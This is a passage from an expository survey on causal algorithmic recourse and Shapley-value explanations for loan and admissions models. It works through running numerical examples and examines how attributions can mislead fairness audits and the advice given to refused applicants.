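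The same could happen to the applicant. Suppose that the noise in savings is normally distributed with variance 1, and that its values before and after the plan have a correlation of 0.9. The noise afterwards is then −1.8 on average, with a standard deviation of about 0.44. Raising income by 6 gives expected savings of 0.2 and a 68 per cent chance of approval, whereas approval was certain under the three-step calculation. For a 90 per cent chance, income would have to rise by about 6.7. The risk comes from choosing the cheapest plan, which only just reaches the threshold. An applicant who could hold savings at 0 would avoid this risk, but at a cost of 9.

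Someone who has only a snapshot of applicants cannot estimate the correlation between a person's noise before and after recourse. Plečko and colleagues propose trying several values to see how much the predictions change. They did this with data on 10,459 applicants for home equity credit, predicting scores after recourse for people with many late payments and high balances. As expected, the predicted scores spread out more when they assumed a weaker correlation.

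This approach still requires a condition called post-recourse stability, which means that the lasting part of the noise stays the same and the circumstantial part comes from the same distribution as before. The condition fails if applicants do better on a second attempt simply because they have had practice. A lender can check the condition by keeping records of the same people before and after they act. In simulations with 5,000 ordinary records and 500 from people who had acted, Plečko and colleagues' statistical test could detect a case in which everyone's position relative to similar people had improved. When the condition fails, they recommend learning the effects directly from the paired before-and-after records, which requires more such records.

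### People who cannot do what the plan says

Advising someone to raise their income by 6 units is no use if they care for a relative all day. Earlier researchers mostly applied the same list of changeable features to everyone. Budde, Majumdar and colleagues (2026), in *From Universal to Individualized Actionability*, let each person rule out some features entirely and rank or score the rest by how hard they are to change.

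The experiment used a semi-synthetic loan data set with seven features, of which four were changeable: income, savings, loan amount and loan duration. An exact solver, given the full causal model, searched for the plan that required the smallest changes. It could recommend only plans that led to a profile at least as likely, given the data, as the person's current one. A faster solver, based on neural networks, favoured more likely profiles but did not require them. The table gives the share of refused people for whom each solver found a plan that reversed the decision.

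| Features each person can change | Exact solver | Neural solver | Neural solver's profiles that were likely enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 96% | 100% | 89% |
| 3 | 80% | 100% | 69% |
| 2 | 54% | 99% | 48% |
| 1 | 22% | 84% | 26% |

When only one feature could be changed, the exact solver found no plan for almost four in five people. The neural solver appears to do much better, but mostly by recommending unusual combinations of features, which people may find hard to reach. For the exact solver, the average cost of a successful plan rose only slightly, from 0.057 to 0.077. This average excludes people without a plan, so a lender that reported only the average would miss most of the harm.

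Rankings had milder effects. When people ranked the four features without ruling any out, the exact solver still found plans for 96 per cent of them. But between 39 and 49 per cent of these people received a plan that involved their least preferred feature, compared with 61 per cent when the solver ignored the rankings. Such a plan is harmless if the feature is only difficult to change but useless if the person cannot change it, so a lender has to ask separately which features are difficult to change and which are impossible.

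Budde and colleagues drew the constraints at random instead of asking applicants, so the percentages describe the solvers, not any actual population. In a further simulation, they gave people a race label that affected only which features they could change. The groups then differed in how much effort their plans required, and non-white women fared worst because women's plans already required more. These gaps follow from the simulation's assumptions, but an audit that treated everyone as able to change the same features would have missed them.

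### A better score and a better borrower

All of these plans aim to win the model's approval, and some actions can do that without improving the real outcome, such as borrowing from family to raise a bank balance. *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)* (König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup, 2022) describes such actions as gaming the predictor.

In their main example, a hospital keeps out visitors who probably have Covid, using a model whose inputs include symptoms. A visitor who takes cough drops may get a lower predicted risk, but is just as likely to be infected. Vaccination lowers both the predicted and the actual risk. A method that looks only for the easiest way to get past the model will recommend the cough drops.

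The hospital could make its model rely less on symptoms, but symptoms are informative and the model would become less accurate. König and colleagues leave them in and change the advice. If Y = 1 stands for a favourable real outcome, their search is

minimise cost(a), subject to P(Y = 1 after action a, given x) ≥ γ

where γ is a chosen level of confidence, such as 0.95. Only the causes of Y can help to meet this condition, so actions such as taking cough drops drop out of the search.

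The three steps require the person's current Y, which is unknown because the model's purpose is to predict it. The method therefore infers the noise terms, applies the action and recomputes Y for each possible current value, then weights the results by the predicted probabilities of those values. If only the causal graph is available, and there are no hidden confounders, the method can instead estimate the average effect among people who share all the features that the action does not influence. For vaccination, these might be visitors with the same postcode.

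People who really improve still need the model to notice. König and colleagues prove that if there are no hidden confounders, acting on the causes of Y leaves the relationship between the features and Y intact. A model that predicted optimally beforehand therefore goes on doing so, provided that the new profiles resemble some in its training data. Among similar people who follow the advice, its average score then equals their probability of a good outcome, γ. (For the version tailored to one individual, the proof needs a special predictor that also uses the person's earlier profile.)

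A guarantee of acceptance follows from simple arithmetic. Let t be the approval threshold and η the share of people accepted. Accepted people score at most 1 and refused people at most t, so the average score γ cannot exceed η + (1 − η)·t. Rearranged, this is

η ≥ (γ − t) / (1 − t)

With γ = 0.95 and t = 0.5, at least 90 per cent are accepted. With γ = 0.75, the guarantee falls to 50 per cent.

König and colleagues compared the three approaches on four synthetic or semi-synthetic data sets, with 200 people in each of ten runs. They knew the true causal model for each data set, so they could simulate what would happen to each person. Wherever gaming was possible and easy, counterfactual explanations and causal recourse both had improvement rates close to zero. In a hiring example, both methods recommended that every applicant polish their GitHub profile, for instance by adding commits, while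 the improvement-focused method recommended a degree or more experience. Where every feature was a cause of the outcome, causal recourse led to improvement for only about half of the people, because it used a target threshold of 0.5.

They also trained new models of similar accuracy on the same data. The new models were unlikely to accept people who had followed the older kinds of advice, but they accepted people who had followed the improvement-focused method about as often as before. Banks regularly retrain their models, so this may matter more to an applicant than whether gaming is wrong.

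Improvement takes more effort than gaming, since a degree takes longer than a better GitHub profile. König and colleagues argue that improvement still serves both sides. A lender that guarantees to honour gaming commits itself to wrong decisions, and without a guarantee, applicants may do the work and find that the model has changed. This argument is strongest for plans that take months or years. An applicant who can reapply next week, before any retraining, has a good reason to prefer gaming. König and colleagues also allow that gaming may be justified when a model performs a morally questionable task.

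### Advice followed by retraining

If enough applicants follow a lender's advice, next year's data will look different, and the lender will train its next model on them. Opening dummy credit card accounts might raise a person's credit score for a while, but once many people do it, the number of accounts says less about who repays. Avasarala, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse*, model this cycle and look for a scoring rule that survives it. Each round goes as follows:

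1. The lender publishes a linear score, the sum of an applicant's features multiplied by weights.
2. It recommends to each applicant the action that maximises the new score minus the cost of acting. Costs grow with the square of the change, and a parameter κ makes all actions cheaper as it increases.
3. The action spreads through a linear causal model to other features and to the real outcome.
4. The lender retrains the weights on the changed data.

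In the running example, suppose the costs of 1 and 3 multiply the squares of the changes. The recommended action is then to raise income by κ/2 and savings by κ/3, rather than income alone, because squared costs spread the effort over several features. In this model, every applicant with the same costs receives the same recommendation, however far they are from approval.

A model is stable if retraining it on the data it brings about gives the same weights. Avasarala and colleagues prove that repeated retraining leads to a stable model if people's reactions are weak enough compared with how firmly the data determine the best weights. Each round of retraining then moves the weights less than the round before. If reactions are too strong, the lender may keep retraining without reaching a stable model. Reactions are stronger when actions are easy and when a change in one feature causes large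 changes in others. A stable model is not necessarily the best possible one, but the same conditions limit how far apart the two can be.

Their first test used a semi-synthetic loan data set with seven features. Full retraining settled quickly when κ was small, but never settled when κ was 5, 10 or 15. The second test used records of 30,000 credit card clients in Taiwan, reduced to six features, and full retraining settled within a few rounds at every value of κ they tried. A procedure that adjusts the weights only slightly in each round made steady progress on both data sets, although in some settings it had not fully settled after 1,000 rounds.

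The proven condition guaranteed success only for κ below about 0.00000001 on both data sets, roughly 500 million times smaller than 5, the lowest value with a reported failure. The theorem helps explain why strong reactions cause trouble, but a lender could not use it to decide whether retraining is safe.

Avasarala and colleagues also compared the stable model with one trained as if nobody would react. The stable model predicted better after people had acted, and its advantage grew with κ. In another run, with κ at 7, they ruled out direct changes to savings in the loan data and to the credit limit in the Taiwan data. Actions on other features still changed both substantially, as they change savings in the income plan.

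The Taiwan records are real, but a linear model fitted to them simulates how the effects of each action spread. The outcome is a probability from a logistic regression, not a record of whether anyone later repaid. The comparison also measures prediction error, which can fall without anyone becoming more likely to repay.

The score that Avasarala and colleagues use has no constant term, which may account for some of the instability and some of the benefit. Everyone receives the same advice, so all applicants' features shift by the same amount, and so do their outcomes. A linear model with a constant term, fitted by least squares, could absorb such a shift without changing its weights.

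### What lenders know and what applicants want to know

Few lenders could write down the equations that these methods need. Karimi and colleagues say the main limitation of their approach is that it relies on the true causal model, which is rarely known. They reply that the same criticism applies to any method that recommends actions in the real world. Telling the applicant to raise savings by 3 and leave everything else alone also makes a causal claim, that nothing else will change as a result. König and colleagues say more bluntly that guiding action is impossible without causal knowledge.

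This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that a nearest counterfactual avoids the problem, but it does not show that a lender with a doubtful graph should start issuing plans. The survey *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports that nobody can guarantee recourse without the full causal model, but that a probabilistic method using only the graph can find plans that are likely to work. For improvement, the lender must also know what causes repayment, and it sees repayment only from people it has lent to.

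Paired records like those Plečko and colleagues recommend would help, but a lender can collect them only by giving advice and following up. The records would cover only people the model had refused. The methods can correct for who chooses to act only if that choice depends on features the lender has recorded. If only the most determined applicants follow the advice, and the data don't measure determination, the advice will look more effective than it is.

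Lenders also have to know what actions cost applicants. The running example assumed a cost of 3 for a unit of savings and 1 for a unit of income, and halving the cost of savings reversed the recommendation. Budde and colleagues suggest asking applicants to mark what they cannot change and rank the rest, which is quick but far less precise than a numerical cost. Lenders may often do better to describe several workable plans and let the applicant choose. Wachter and colleagues similarly suggest offering several counterfactuals, since the smallest change is not always the most helpful one to know about.

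Even a perfect plan doesn't give people a reason for the decision, which they also want. If the bank had recorded the applicant's savings wrongly, the advice to earn 6 more would not reveal the error, because it never mentions savings, the only feature the model uses. König and colleagues accept this point and separate recourse from contestability, the ability to challenge a decision as mistaken or unfair. A plan has to reflect how the world will respond to it, but someone challenging a decision needs an explanation that reflects how the model reached its result.

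König and colleagues give the example of someone kept out of an event because a model associates their country of origin with a high risk of Covid. Advice to get vaccinated might well lower the risk, but it would hide the grounds for complaint. They would therefore also tell the person that their predicted risk would have been lower with a different country of origin. The person can't change their country of origin, but they could take this statement to a lawyer. The statement is also a counterfactual explanation of the kind that Wachter and colleagues proposed, so a lender can explain a decision as well as recommend actions without computing an attribution.

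## When causal attributions misdescribe what the model computes

Someone who contests a decision may need to know whether the model used a particular input, such as their country of origin. Marginal Shapley values can help, because they give zero to any input the model doesn't use. Conditional, asymmetric and causal values can give such an input a nonzero value. In the running example, asymmetric values with the cause first gave income a third of the credit for a score that the bank computed from savings alone. A smaller example, with two features that always match, shows that causal knowledge can reverse the attributions.

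### Two functions that agree on every applicant

Let X1 record whether a loan applicant belongs to a city's majority ethnic group (1) or to a minority (0), and let X2 record whether the applicant lives in a postcode that the bank favours (1) or not (0). Half the applicants have each value. Because of past discrimination in housing, group membership determines where people live, so X1 causes X2 and the two are always equal. Now take two scoring functions:

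f = x2

g = x1

The first model uses only the postcode and the second uses only the group, but they return the same score for every real applicant. Janzing and colleagues used the same kind of pair to argue against conditional values. Adding a causal direction between the two features extends the test to methods that use causal knowledge.

For an applicant with the values (1, 1), both functions return 1. The average score is 1/2, so the attributions have to share out 1/2. Every method agrees that v({}) = 1/2 and v({1,2}) = 1. They can differ only when a single feature is known:

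| Value function | f: v({1}) | f: v({2}) | g: v({1}) | g: v({2}) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 1/2 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Conditional | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Causal | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |

For f, the conditional version again gives each feature 1/4. If the cause always comes first, X1 receives 1 − 1/2 = 1/2 and X2 receives 1 − 1 = 0. The next table gives all the results, with the attribution to X1 listed first.

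| Method | f (reads only X2) | g (reads only X1) |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 0, 1/2 | 1/2, 0 |
| Conditional | 1/4, 1/4 | 1/4, 1/4 |
| Asymmetric, cause first | 1/2, 0 | 1/2, 0 |
| Asymmetric, effect first | 0, 1/2 | 0, 1/2 |
| Causal | 1/4, 1/4 | 1/2, 0 |
| Causal, cause first | 1/2, 0 | 1/2, 0 |
| Causal, effect first | 0, 1/2 | 1/2, 0 |

For f, asymmetric values with the cause first give credit to ethnicity, which the function does not read, and none to postcode, which it does. An auditor who took these values as a description of the program would wrongly conclude that the bank uses ethnicity and not postcodes. If the bank then removed ethnicity from its application form, every score would stay the same. Putting the effect first corrects the result for f but causes the opposite error for g, where ethnicity gets zero although the function reads nothing else.

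Conditional and asymmetric values cannot distinguish f from g because they average only over people who exist, and f and g agree on all of them. Causal values can distinguish them because setting the postcode from outside does not change the applicant's ethnicity. Half of the cases in the average are then (0, 1), a combination that never occurs in the data. For this combination, f returns 1 and g returns 0.

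That difference disappears if the cause always comes first, because the calculation then never sets the postcode while ethnicity is unknown. The results equal the asymmetric values, as Sun and colleagues also note. If the effects come first instead, causal values describe the function as accurately as marginal ones. Setting an effect does not change its causes, so the features still unknown keep their ordinary distribution, as they do under the marginal value function.

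Causal values are hard to interpret even when they differ between the two functions. The causal values (1/4, 1/4) belong to a function that uses only the postcode. Under the marginal version, the same pair would belong to a function that averages the two inputs, whose causal values are 3/8 and 1/8. Publishing the direct and indirect effects of Heskes and colleagues separately would remove the ambiguity. In f, all of ethnicity's 1/4 is indirect, and in g, all of its 1/2 is direct. A feature that the function never reads has a direct effect of zero in any ordering, because changing its value while leaving the other inputs alone cannot change the score.

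Real features seldom match perfectly. If postcode matched ethnicity for 90 per cent of each group, the conditional values for the same applicant would be 0.2 for ethnicity and 0.3 for postcode in f, and 0.3 and 0.2 in g. Asymmetric values with the cause first would be 0.4 for ethnicity and 0.1 for postcode in f, and 0.5 and 0 in g. Both methods can now distinguish the functions, which give different outputs for a tenth of the applicants, but asymmetric values still assign most of the credit in f to ethnicity, which f does not use.

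In *The many Shapley values for model explanation*, Sundararajan and Najmi fitted a linear model of disease progression to data on 442 diabetes patients. The model gave weight to only three of its ten features: body mass index, blood pressure and one blood measurement. Conditional values nevertheless gave some credit to the other seven. They warn that someone who requires a model not to use a feature could wrongly conclude from such values that it does.

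### Counting the same information twice

Listing a copy as a separate feature splits the original's conditional credit, and it can also change the credit of features that have no copy. Kumar and colleagues show this with features A and B, and a feature C that always equals B. Write Δ(A | S) for what A adds to the expected score once the features in S are known. If the explanation covers only A and B, then

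φA = 1/2 × Δ(A | nothing) + 1/2 × Δ(A | B)

If it also covers C, A comes before both copies in only a third of the orders, and

φA = 1/3 × Δ(A | nothing) + 2/3 × Δ(A | B)

The two results differ whenever A and B interact, even though the scores have not changed.

For example, suppose a bank's function returns 1 for applicants who have a steady job (A = 1) and belong to the majority group (B = 1), and 0 for everyone else. The two features are independent, and each is 1 for half of the applicants. The average score is 1/4, so the attributions for an applicant with both features sum to 1 − 1/4 = 3/4.

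| Features in the explanation | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 3/8 | 3/8 | not included |
| A, B and C | 5/12 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| A, B and C, with B always before C | 5/12 | 1/3 | 0 |

In the first row, group membership matters as much as having a job, but in the second it appears to matter less than half as much. Kumar and colleagues point out that two fairness audits of the same function would therefore give different results if B is a sensitive feature and C is not. A bank could exploit this by recording the same information many times. With nine identical features instead of two, each would receive an attribution of only about 0.03.

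Kumar and colleagues say that asymmetric values avoid the problem if the analyst knows that C is an effect of B, because C then receives zero and the other attributions don't change. C does receive zero, but the last row of the table shows that A can still gain credit when the analyst doesn't know whether A comes before or after B. Three orders put B before C, and A comes first in only one of them. The attributions of A and B stay the same if they don't interact, or if the analyst also knows where A belongs in the order.

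Adding a copy of a feature that the function doesn't use leaves marginal values unchanged, but these values do depend on which copy the function uses. If it uses C, the sensitive feature B receives a value of zero.

### A test for discrimination in admissions

Frye and colleagues propose asymmetric values as a test for unfair discrimination. They assume that a sensitive attribute can acceptably affect a decision through some routes but not others. In university admissions, for example, men and women may apply to different departments, some of which have lower admission rates. If that is an acceptable reason for men and women to be admitted at different rates overall, department is a resolving variable. Any influence of gender that does not pass through department counts as unresolved discrimination.

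Frye and colleagues measure it by revealing department before gender and using the conditional value function. They tried this on two synthetic data sets that recorded gender, department and test score. Men and women had the same distribution of test scores, but 80 per cent of women and 20 per cent of men applied to the more competitive department.

In the fair data set, admission depended only on department and test score, and the university admitted 62 per cent of men and 38 per cent of women. In the unfair data set, admission also depended on an unrecorded referral, which two thirds of men and one third of women had. The university then admitted 64 per cent of men and 36 per cent of women. It would therefore be hard to tell from the admission rates alone which data set was unfair.

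Frye and colleagues trained a neural network on each data set and computed global attributions. Gender's asymmetric value was close to zero for the fair data and clearly above zero for the unfair data. Without the referrals, gender helped predict who got in, even among applicants to the same department.

A value near zero means that gender adds no predictive accuracy once department is known, but the function may still depend on gender. Frye and colleagues say each network's output varies with all three recorded features.

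A model could in fact discriminate openly and still pass. Suppose that a department has equal numbers of male and female applicants and admitted 60 per cent of each. A model gives every man a 0.7 chance of admission and every woman a 0.3 chance. Accuracy is again the average probability given to the true outcome. Before gender is known, the expected chance is 0.5 for everyone, so accuracy is 0.5. Once gender is known, it becomes

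men: 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.54

women: 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.46

The average is still 0.5, so gender's global value is exactly zero, even though gender is the only feature the model uses. The same cancellation occurs with any model if past outcomes did not depend on gender within departments, as in the fair data set. So, apart from sampling error, any classifier would have passed the test on that data.

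The test is therefore better evidence about the admissions process behind the data than about the classifier. Someone auditing the classifier should look at the individual attributions before averaging them. In the example, these are +0.2 for every man and −0.2 for every woman.

A value above zero does not prove that the function uses gender as an input either. If men and women had different test scores, gender could still receive credit in the orders that put it before the score, even if the model used only department and test score. Whether to call that discrimination depends on whether the auditor accepts test scores as another resolving variable.

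### Why an auditor may want to see proxies

Redlining, the practice of refusing loans in neighbourhoods where many minority residents live, is a strong example for people who favour attributing importance to features a model doesn't read. A model can redline without reading anyone's ethnicity. An audit that reported only a zero attribution for ethnicity would describe the model's computation accurately but miss the discrimination. Kumar and colleagues cite earlier researchers who hold that an audit should measure the information in a feature, including whatever the other features reveal about it.

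Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) show in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* how easily a developer could produce such a zero. If the other inputs determine gender, the developer can replace gender in the function with a formula that calculates it from them. The new function has no gender input, so gender's marginal value is zero, but real people get the same scores as before. In the earlier example, a bank would get f by disguising g in this way. The conditional values do not change, which Frye and colleagues consider correct because both functions have the same bias. They also fine-tuned a census income model to depend less on sex. Its predictions hardly changed, but the marginal value for sex fell to zero while the conditional values stayed similar.

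Conditional values can end up describing the data rather than the model. As a model's predictions approach the true probabilities, its conditional value function approaches the probability of the outcome given the known features, which does not depend on the model. Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues showed this with a random forest trained to predict LSD use from the use of ten other drugs. They trained a separate forest on each of the 1,024 subsets of these features and computed Shapley values from their accuracy. The results agreed with the conditional values of the original forest. Such values are useful to someone studying drug use, but they give an auditor little information about how one accurate model differs from another.

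The defenders' other argument is that behaviour on impossible inputs is irrelevant. The *shapr* paper says that a model's output there "holds little practical relevance". Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues tested this with synthetic data in which 20 features were all noisy readings of one hidden value. In 1 per cent of cases, the first five features disagreed with the rest. An isolation forest, an algorithm for finding outliers, learned to detect these cases perfectly. An explanation counted as correct if it gave those five features the largest attributions. Marginal values failed this test for a quarter of the outliers when there was very little noise, and for two thirds at the highest noise level. Conditional values failed far less often. Many of the composite cases that the marginal method averages over are outliers.

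This is a serious failure for anyone who wants to know what is odd about a case. But calling it a failure relies on a standard of correctness that suits one side, as the linear tests of Janzing and colleagues do. The forest does flag the composite cases, so the marginal values accurately describe its behaviour, but on inputs that don't interest the analyst.

A method can distinguish f from g only by relying on impossible inputs, and that reliance also lets a developer manipulate the method. Some researchers have looked for a compromise.

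*Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics, 2023) uses the compromise described earlier, which averages only over realistic composite cases. As in the product example, this method cannot separate f from g when one feature determines the other, because both functions get (1/4, 1/4). It helps more when mismatches are common enough to count as realistic. If all four combinations count as realistic, the method becomes the marginal version and separates f from g.

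*Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (2022) weakens the guarantee instead. A feature is certain to receive zero only if it affects neither the function nor how common an input is. The method multiplies the function's output by the density of the data, so that rare inputs count for little. Taufiq and colleagues object that the method then explains this product rather than the function. For two independent standard normal features and f = exp(x1²/2), the density cancels the dependence on x1, leaving a product that depends only on x2. The method therefore gives x1 zero, although x1 is the only feature the function uses.

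The combination (0, 1) matters more in practice if it could become possible. If new housing brings minority residents into the favoured postcode, f will give them a score of 1 and g will give them 0, even though the two functions discriminated identically before. An auditor who expects the population to change therefore has good reason to ask which input the function uses.

Detecting proxies does not require conditional values either. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, describes an "Equal Treatment Inspector", a second classifier trained to predict a protected attribute from the Shapley values of a model's decisions. If it does better than chance, the model treats the groups differently, even if both have the same approval rate. For f, the marginal value of the postcode is +1/2 for every majority applicant and −1/2 for every minority applicant,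 so the inspector would identify everyone's group correctly. The marginal values show that f uses the postcode, and the inspector shows that the postcode's effects differ by group. The inspector would also flag a feature with a legitimate use, such as lifting ability in the moving company's hiring software, so someone still has to judge whether the difference is justified.

Ferrara also proposes a test for auditors who can see inputs and rankings but not the scoring function. It measures whether the ranking still depends on the protected attribute after accounting for the other features. The test gives the same result for f and g, because ethnicity explains nothing more about either ranking once postcode is accounted for. To find out which function a bank uses, an auditor has to inspect the program or run it on mismatched inputs.

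### Which claim each method supports

Raskutti and colleagues sort claims about features by what it would mean for the feature to be irrelevant, which they call its null importance. Their marginal null concerns whether a feature is statistically independent of the outcome and has nothing to do with marginal Shapley values. Applied to the scores of f and g, their categories give these answers:

| Kind of relevance | Question | X1 in f | X1 in g | X2 in f | X2 in g |
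|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Functional | Does the function depend on it as an input? | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Marginal statistical | Does it carry information about the score by itself? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Conditional statistical | Does it add information once the other feature is known? | No | No | No | No |
| Risk-based | Would the best flexible model predict worse without it? | No | No | No | No |
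| Causal | Would changing it in the world change the score? | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Only the functional question has different answers for ethnicity in the two models. The answers to the causal question differ for the postcode, which is why causal values with the cause first could not distinguish the models.

Raskutti and colleagues connect these categories to definitions of fairness. Demographic parity requires marginal statistical irrelevance, meaning that predictions are independent of group. Counterfactual fairness requires causal irrelevance, meaning that changing someone's group would not change the prediction. The function f violates both, although ethnicity is functionally irrelevant to it. A zero marginal Shapley value for ethnicity therefore does not show that a bank's decisions are fair in either sense.

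Freiesleben (2022), in *What Does Explainable AI Explain?*, similarly divides explanations by whether they concern the model or the phenomenon it predicts, and by whether they concern associations or causes. Freiesleben warns that a good explanation of one thing may not explain another at all. But a question about what causes a model's output can still concern either the entries on a form, which marginal values address, or the facts of a person's life, which causal values address.

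If someone has computed the values exactly, a nonzero attribution supports one of the following claims:

| Method | What a nonzero value establishes |
|---|---|
| Marginal | The function uses the feature for some inputs |
| Conditional | Learning the feature changes the expected score, at least when some set of other features is known |
| Asymmetric | The same, for a set of features that the chosen orders allow to come first |
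| Causal | Setting the feature changes the expected score, at least when some set of other features is fixed, provided that the causal model is right |

The empty set is one of these sets. The converses of these claims don't hold, because contributions can cancel, although Raskutti and colleagues know of no evidence that such cancellation is common with causal Shapley values.

They also ran simulations in which they knew the true function, but did not include asymmetric values. In one, three features formed a causal chain and the function used only the last. SAGE, a Shapley method that divides a model's predictive performance among its features, also gave credit to the earlier ones. This is an error if the attributions are meant to show which features the function uses, but the earlier features do affect the outcome through the last one.

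In another simulation, the function used both features in each of several nearly identical pairs. Integrated gradients gave both features high importance. A method that retrains the model without one feature at a time gave neither much importance, because the other feature in the pair could take its place. If a pair consisted of a sensitive feature and its proxy, an auditor who relied on retraining would wrongly conclude that both were unimportant.

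## Whether an attribution tells a person what to change

An applicant who learns which features account for a loan refusal still has to decide what to do next. An attribution divides the difference between the baseline score and the applicant's score among the features. To plan how to get the loan, the applicant needs to know how a change would affect the score, how hard that change would be for the applicant to make, and how far the score is from the approval threshold. The Shapley formula includes none of this information, so any help it gives with planning is indirect.

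### An applicant with an average income

Take another applicant to the bank in the running example, with the same savings, X2 = −3, but an average income, X1 = 0. The score is again 2·(−3) = −6. People with an average income have average savings, so learning this income doesn't move the expected score, and neither does setting it. The marginal, conditional and causal value functions therefore all give v({1}) = 0, and income's attribution is

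½ [0 − 0] + ½ [−6 − (−6)] = 0

Both brackets are zero, so the weights on the orders make no difference. Asymmetric values therefore also assign zero to income and the whole −6 to savings.

A higher income would still get this applicant the loan. The noise in their savings is −3 − 0.5·0 = −3, so if income rises by 6, savings become 0.5·6 − 3 = 0 and the score reaches the threshold of 0. The original applicant, whose income was −2, needed the same rise. Someone with a high income of 4 and savings of −3 also needs it, even though the causal methods give their income a favourable attribution.

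| Income | Savings | Marginal value of income | Conditional or causal | Asymmetric, income first | Rise in income needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | −3 | 0 | −1 | −2 | 6 |
| 0 | −3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| 4 | −3 | 0 | +2 | +4 | 6 |

In a linear model, an attribution is a slope multiplied by a distance. Each extra unit of income adds 0.5 to savings and so 1 to the score, and the asymmetric value of income is this slope of 1 times the distance of X1 from its average. The plan needs only the slope, which is the same for all three people. Anyone who knows the distance can recover the slope by dividing the attribution by it, except for the average earner, for whom this gives 0/0. A lender could avoid the problem by publishing the slope. With a nonlinear model, publishing the slope may not be enough, because the slope between the average and the applicant's value can differ from the slope beyond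 that value.

Attributions also have to add up to the gap, but the effects of changing features don't have to. Suppose the original applicant could bring one feature to its average of 0 and everything downstream responded. Changing income would raise savings from −3 to −2 and the score from −6 to −4, a gain of 2. Changing savings would raise the score by 6.

| | Income | Savings | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
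| Marginal | 0 | −6 | −6 |
| Causal | −1 | −5 | −6 |
| Asymmetric, income first | −2 | −4 | −6 |
| Effect of being at this value, not the average | −2 | −6 | −8 |

The effects total 8 because part of the shortfall in savings comes from the low income, and either change would remove that part. Attributions that sum to −6 therefore cannot match the sizes of both effects. The marginal version gives the correct effect for savings, the asymmetric version gives the correct effect for income, and causal Shapley values give neither correctly.

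### Levers that one method shows and another hides

Causal knowledge helps the original applicant. Marginal values assign zero to their income, so someone who relied on them would think only about savings. Yet under the effort figures assumed earlier, raising income was the easier plan, at 6 against 9. From a causal value of −1, or an asymmetric value of −2, the applicant can see that income is worth looking into, even though it works only through another feature. Neither value shows how large the rise must be or how much effort it would take.

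The same methods can also fail to identify useful changes to inputs later in the causal chain. Suppose savings were always exactly half of income, with no noise, and an applicant had an income of −6 and savings of −3. If income comes first, it receives the whole −6 and savings receive nothing, although the bank's function uses only savings. A gift of 3 from a relative would bring approval, but the attributions don't show this. Marginal values are right about this person's savings but assign nothing to income. Causal Shapley values give −3 to each, so they at least identify both inputs.

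For linear models with a correct causal graph and no confounding, marginal values give the right effect for a feature that influences no other input, such as savings here. Under the same conditions, asymmetric values with causes first give the right effect for a feature that no other input influences, such as income. Both can be wrong for a feature in the middle of a chain.

Outside this simple case, the sign or rank of a causal attribution is a fair guide to what to change only under demanding conditions. The causal order must be right, there must be no hidden common causes, and the effects must be close to additive. If a hidden common cause such as family wealth were the only link between income and savings, asymmetric values would still give income a negative number, but a pay rise would not improve the score. The effects are not additive for Alice, the woman whose bank checks credit only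 for men. She received −1/8 for her sex and −1/8 for her bad credit, but she would still be refused if she repaired her credit, because the bank would not check it.

A negative attribution means only that the applicant's value lowers the score compared with the average. To turn that into advice, the applicant has to know which side of the average they are on, and the effect has to keep its direction as they move. Ranking features by attribution compares the gains from moving each one to its average, not the gains from a month of effort on each. The applicant also has to be able to change the feature, so an attribution of −4 for age may be accurate but useless as advice.

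### Choosing whom to compare with

In the running example, the average score happens to equal the approval threshold. When the two differ, an attribution can explain how far an applicant is from the average rather than from the threshold. Watson (2022) found this with a German credit data set in *Rational Shapley Values*. A model trained on seven features gave applicants an average approval probability of 0.70, and the best threshold for the bank was 0.74. For each of the 189 applicants who scored between the two figures, ordinary attributions must add up to between 0 and 0.04. They explain why these applicants scored slightly above average, but the applicants want to know why they were turned down.

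Watson's remedy is to change the comparison group. The user picks cases that had the outcome they wanted and that resemble them in ways they regard as settled, and computes Shapley values against those cases only. One of the borderline applicants, whom Watson calls Ruth, is 26 and has a score of 0.73. Compared with successful applicants who share her demographic characteristics, she gets these attributions, on the scale of log-odds:

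| Feature | Attribution |
|---|---|
| Age | −0.168 |
| Loan duration | −0.115 |
| Savings | +0.013 |
| Loan amount | +0.061 |
| Job | +0.128 |

Ruth's age has the largest negative attribution, but she cannot change it. The next largest belongs to the duration of the loan, which is about double the group's average, and Watson suggests that she ask for a shorter one. This is a sensible suggestion, and Ruth gets it without having to read through many approved profiles. But Watson does not report rerunning the model with a shorter loan, which would have shown whether the change was enough for approval.

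The choice of group can also reverse a ranking. Watson imagines two patients, Bert and Ernie, with identical medical records and a poor prognosis for diabetes. Bert can't imagine giving up bread and pasta, and Ernie feels the same about meat. When each is compared with a different group, Bert's attributions are 94.9 for body mass index and 29.2 for blood pressure, while Ernie's are 42.6 and 66.9. Watson regards this as a strength, because explanations should serve the person who asks. But if users partly choose the order of the features, that order cannot be independent evidence for the diet they already preferred. Watson also says that planning requires the causal value function, yet computed these numbers with the conditional one.

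Counterfactual SHAP keeps the marginal value function but draws its background data from counterfactuals, which in a loan case are profiles that the model would approve. Suppose the bank in the running example raised its threshold to 4 and refused someone with savings of 1 and a score of 2. Compared with the average, savings receive +2, which suggests that they don't need to change. Compared with an approved profile with the same income and savings of 2, they receive 2 × (1 − 2) = −2, which matches the applicant's 2-point shortfall. In tests on public data sets with models made of many decision trees, Counterfactual SHAP beat existing methods on "counterfactual-ability", a score that its developers proposed along with the method.

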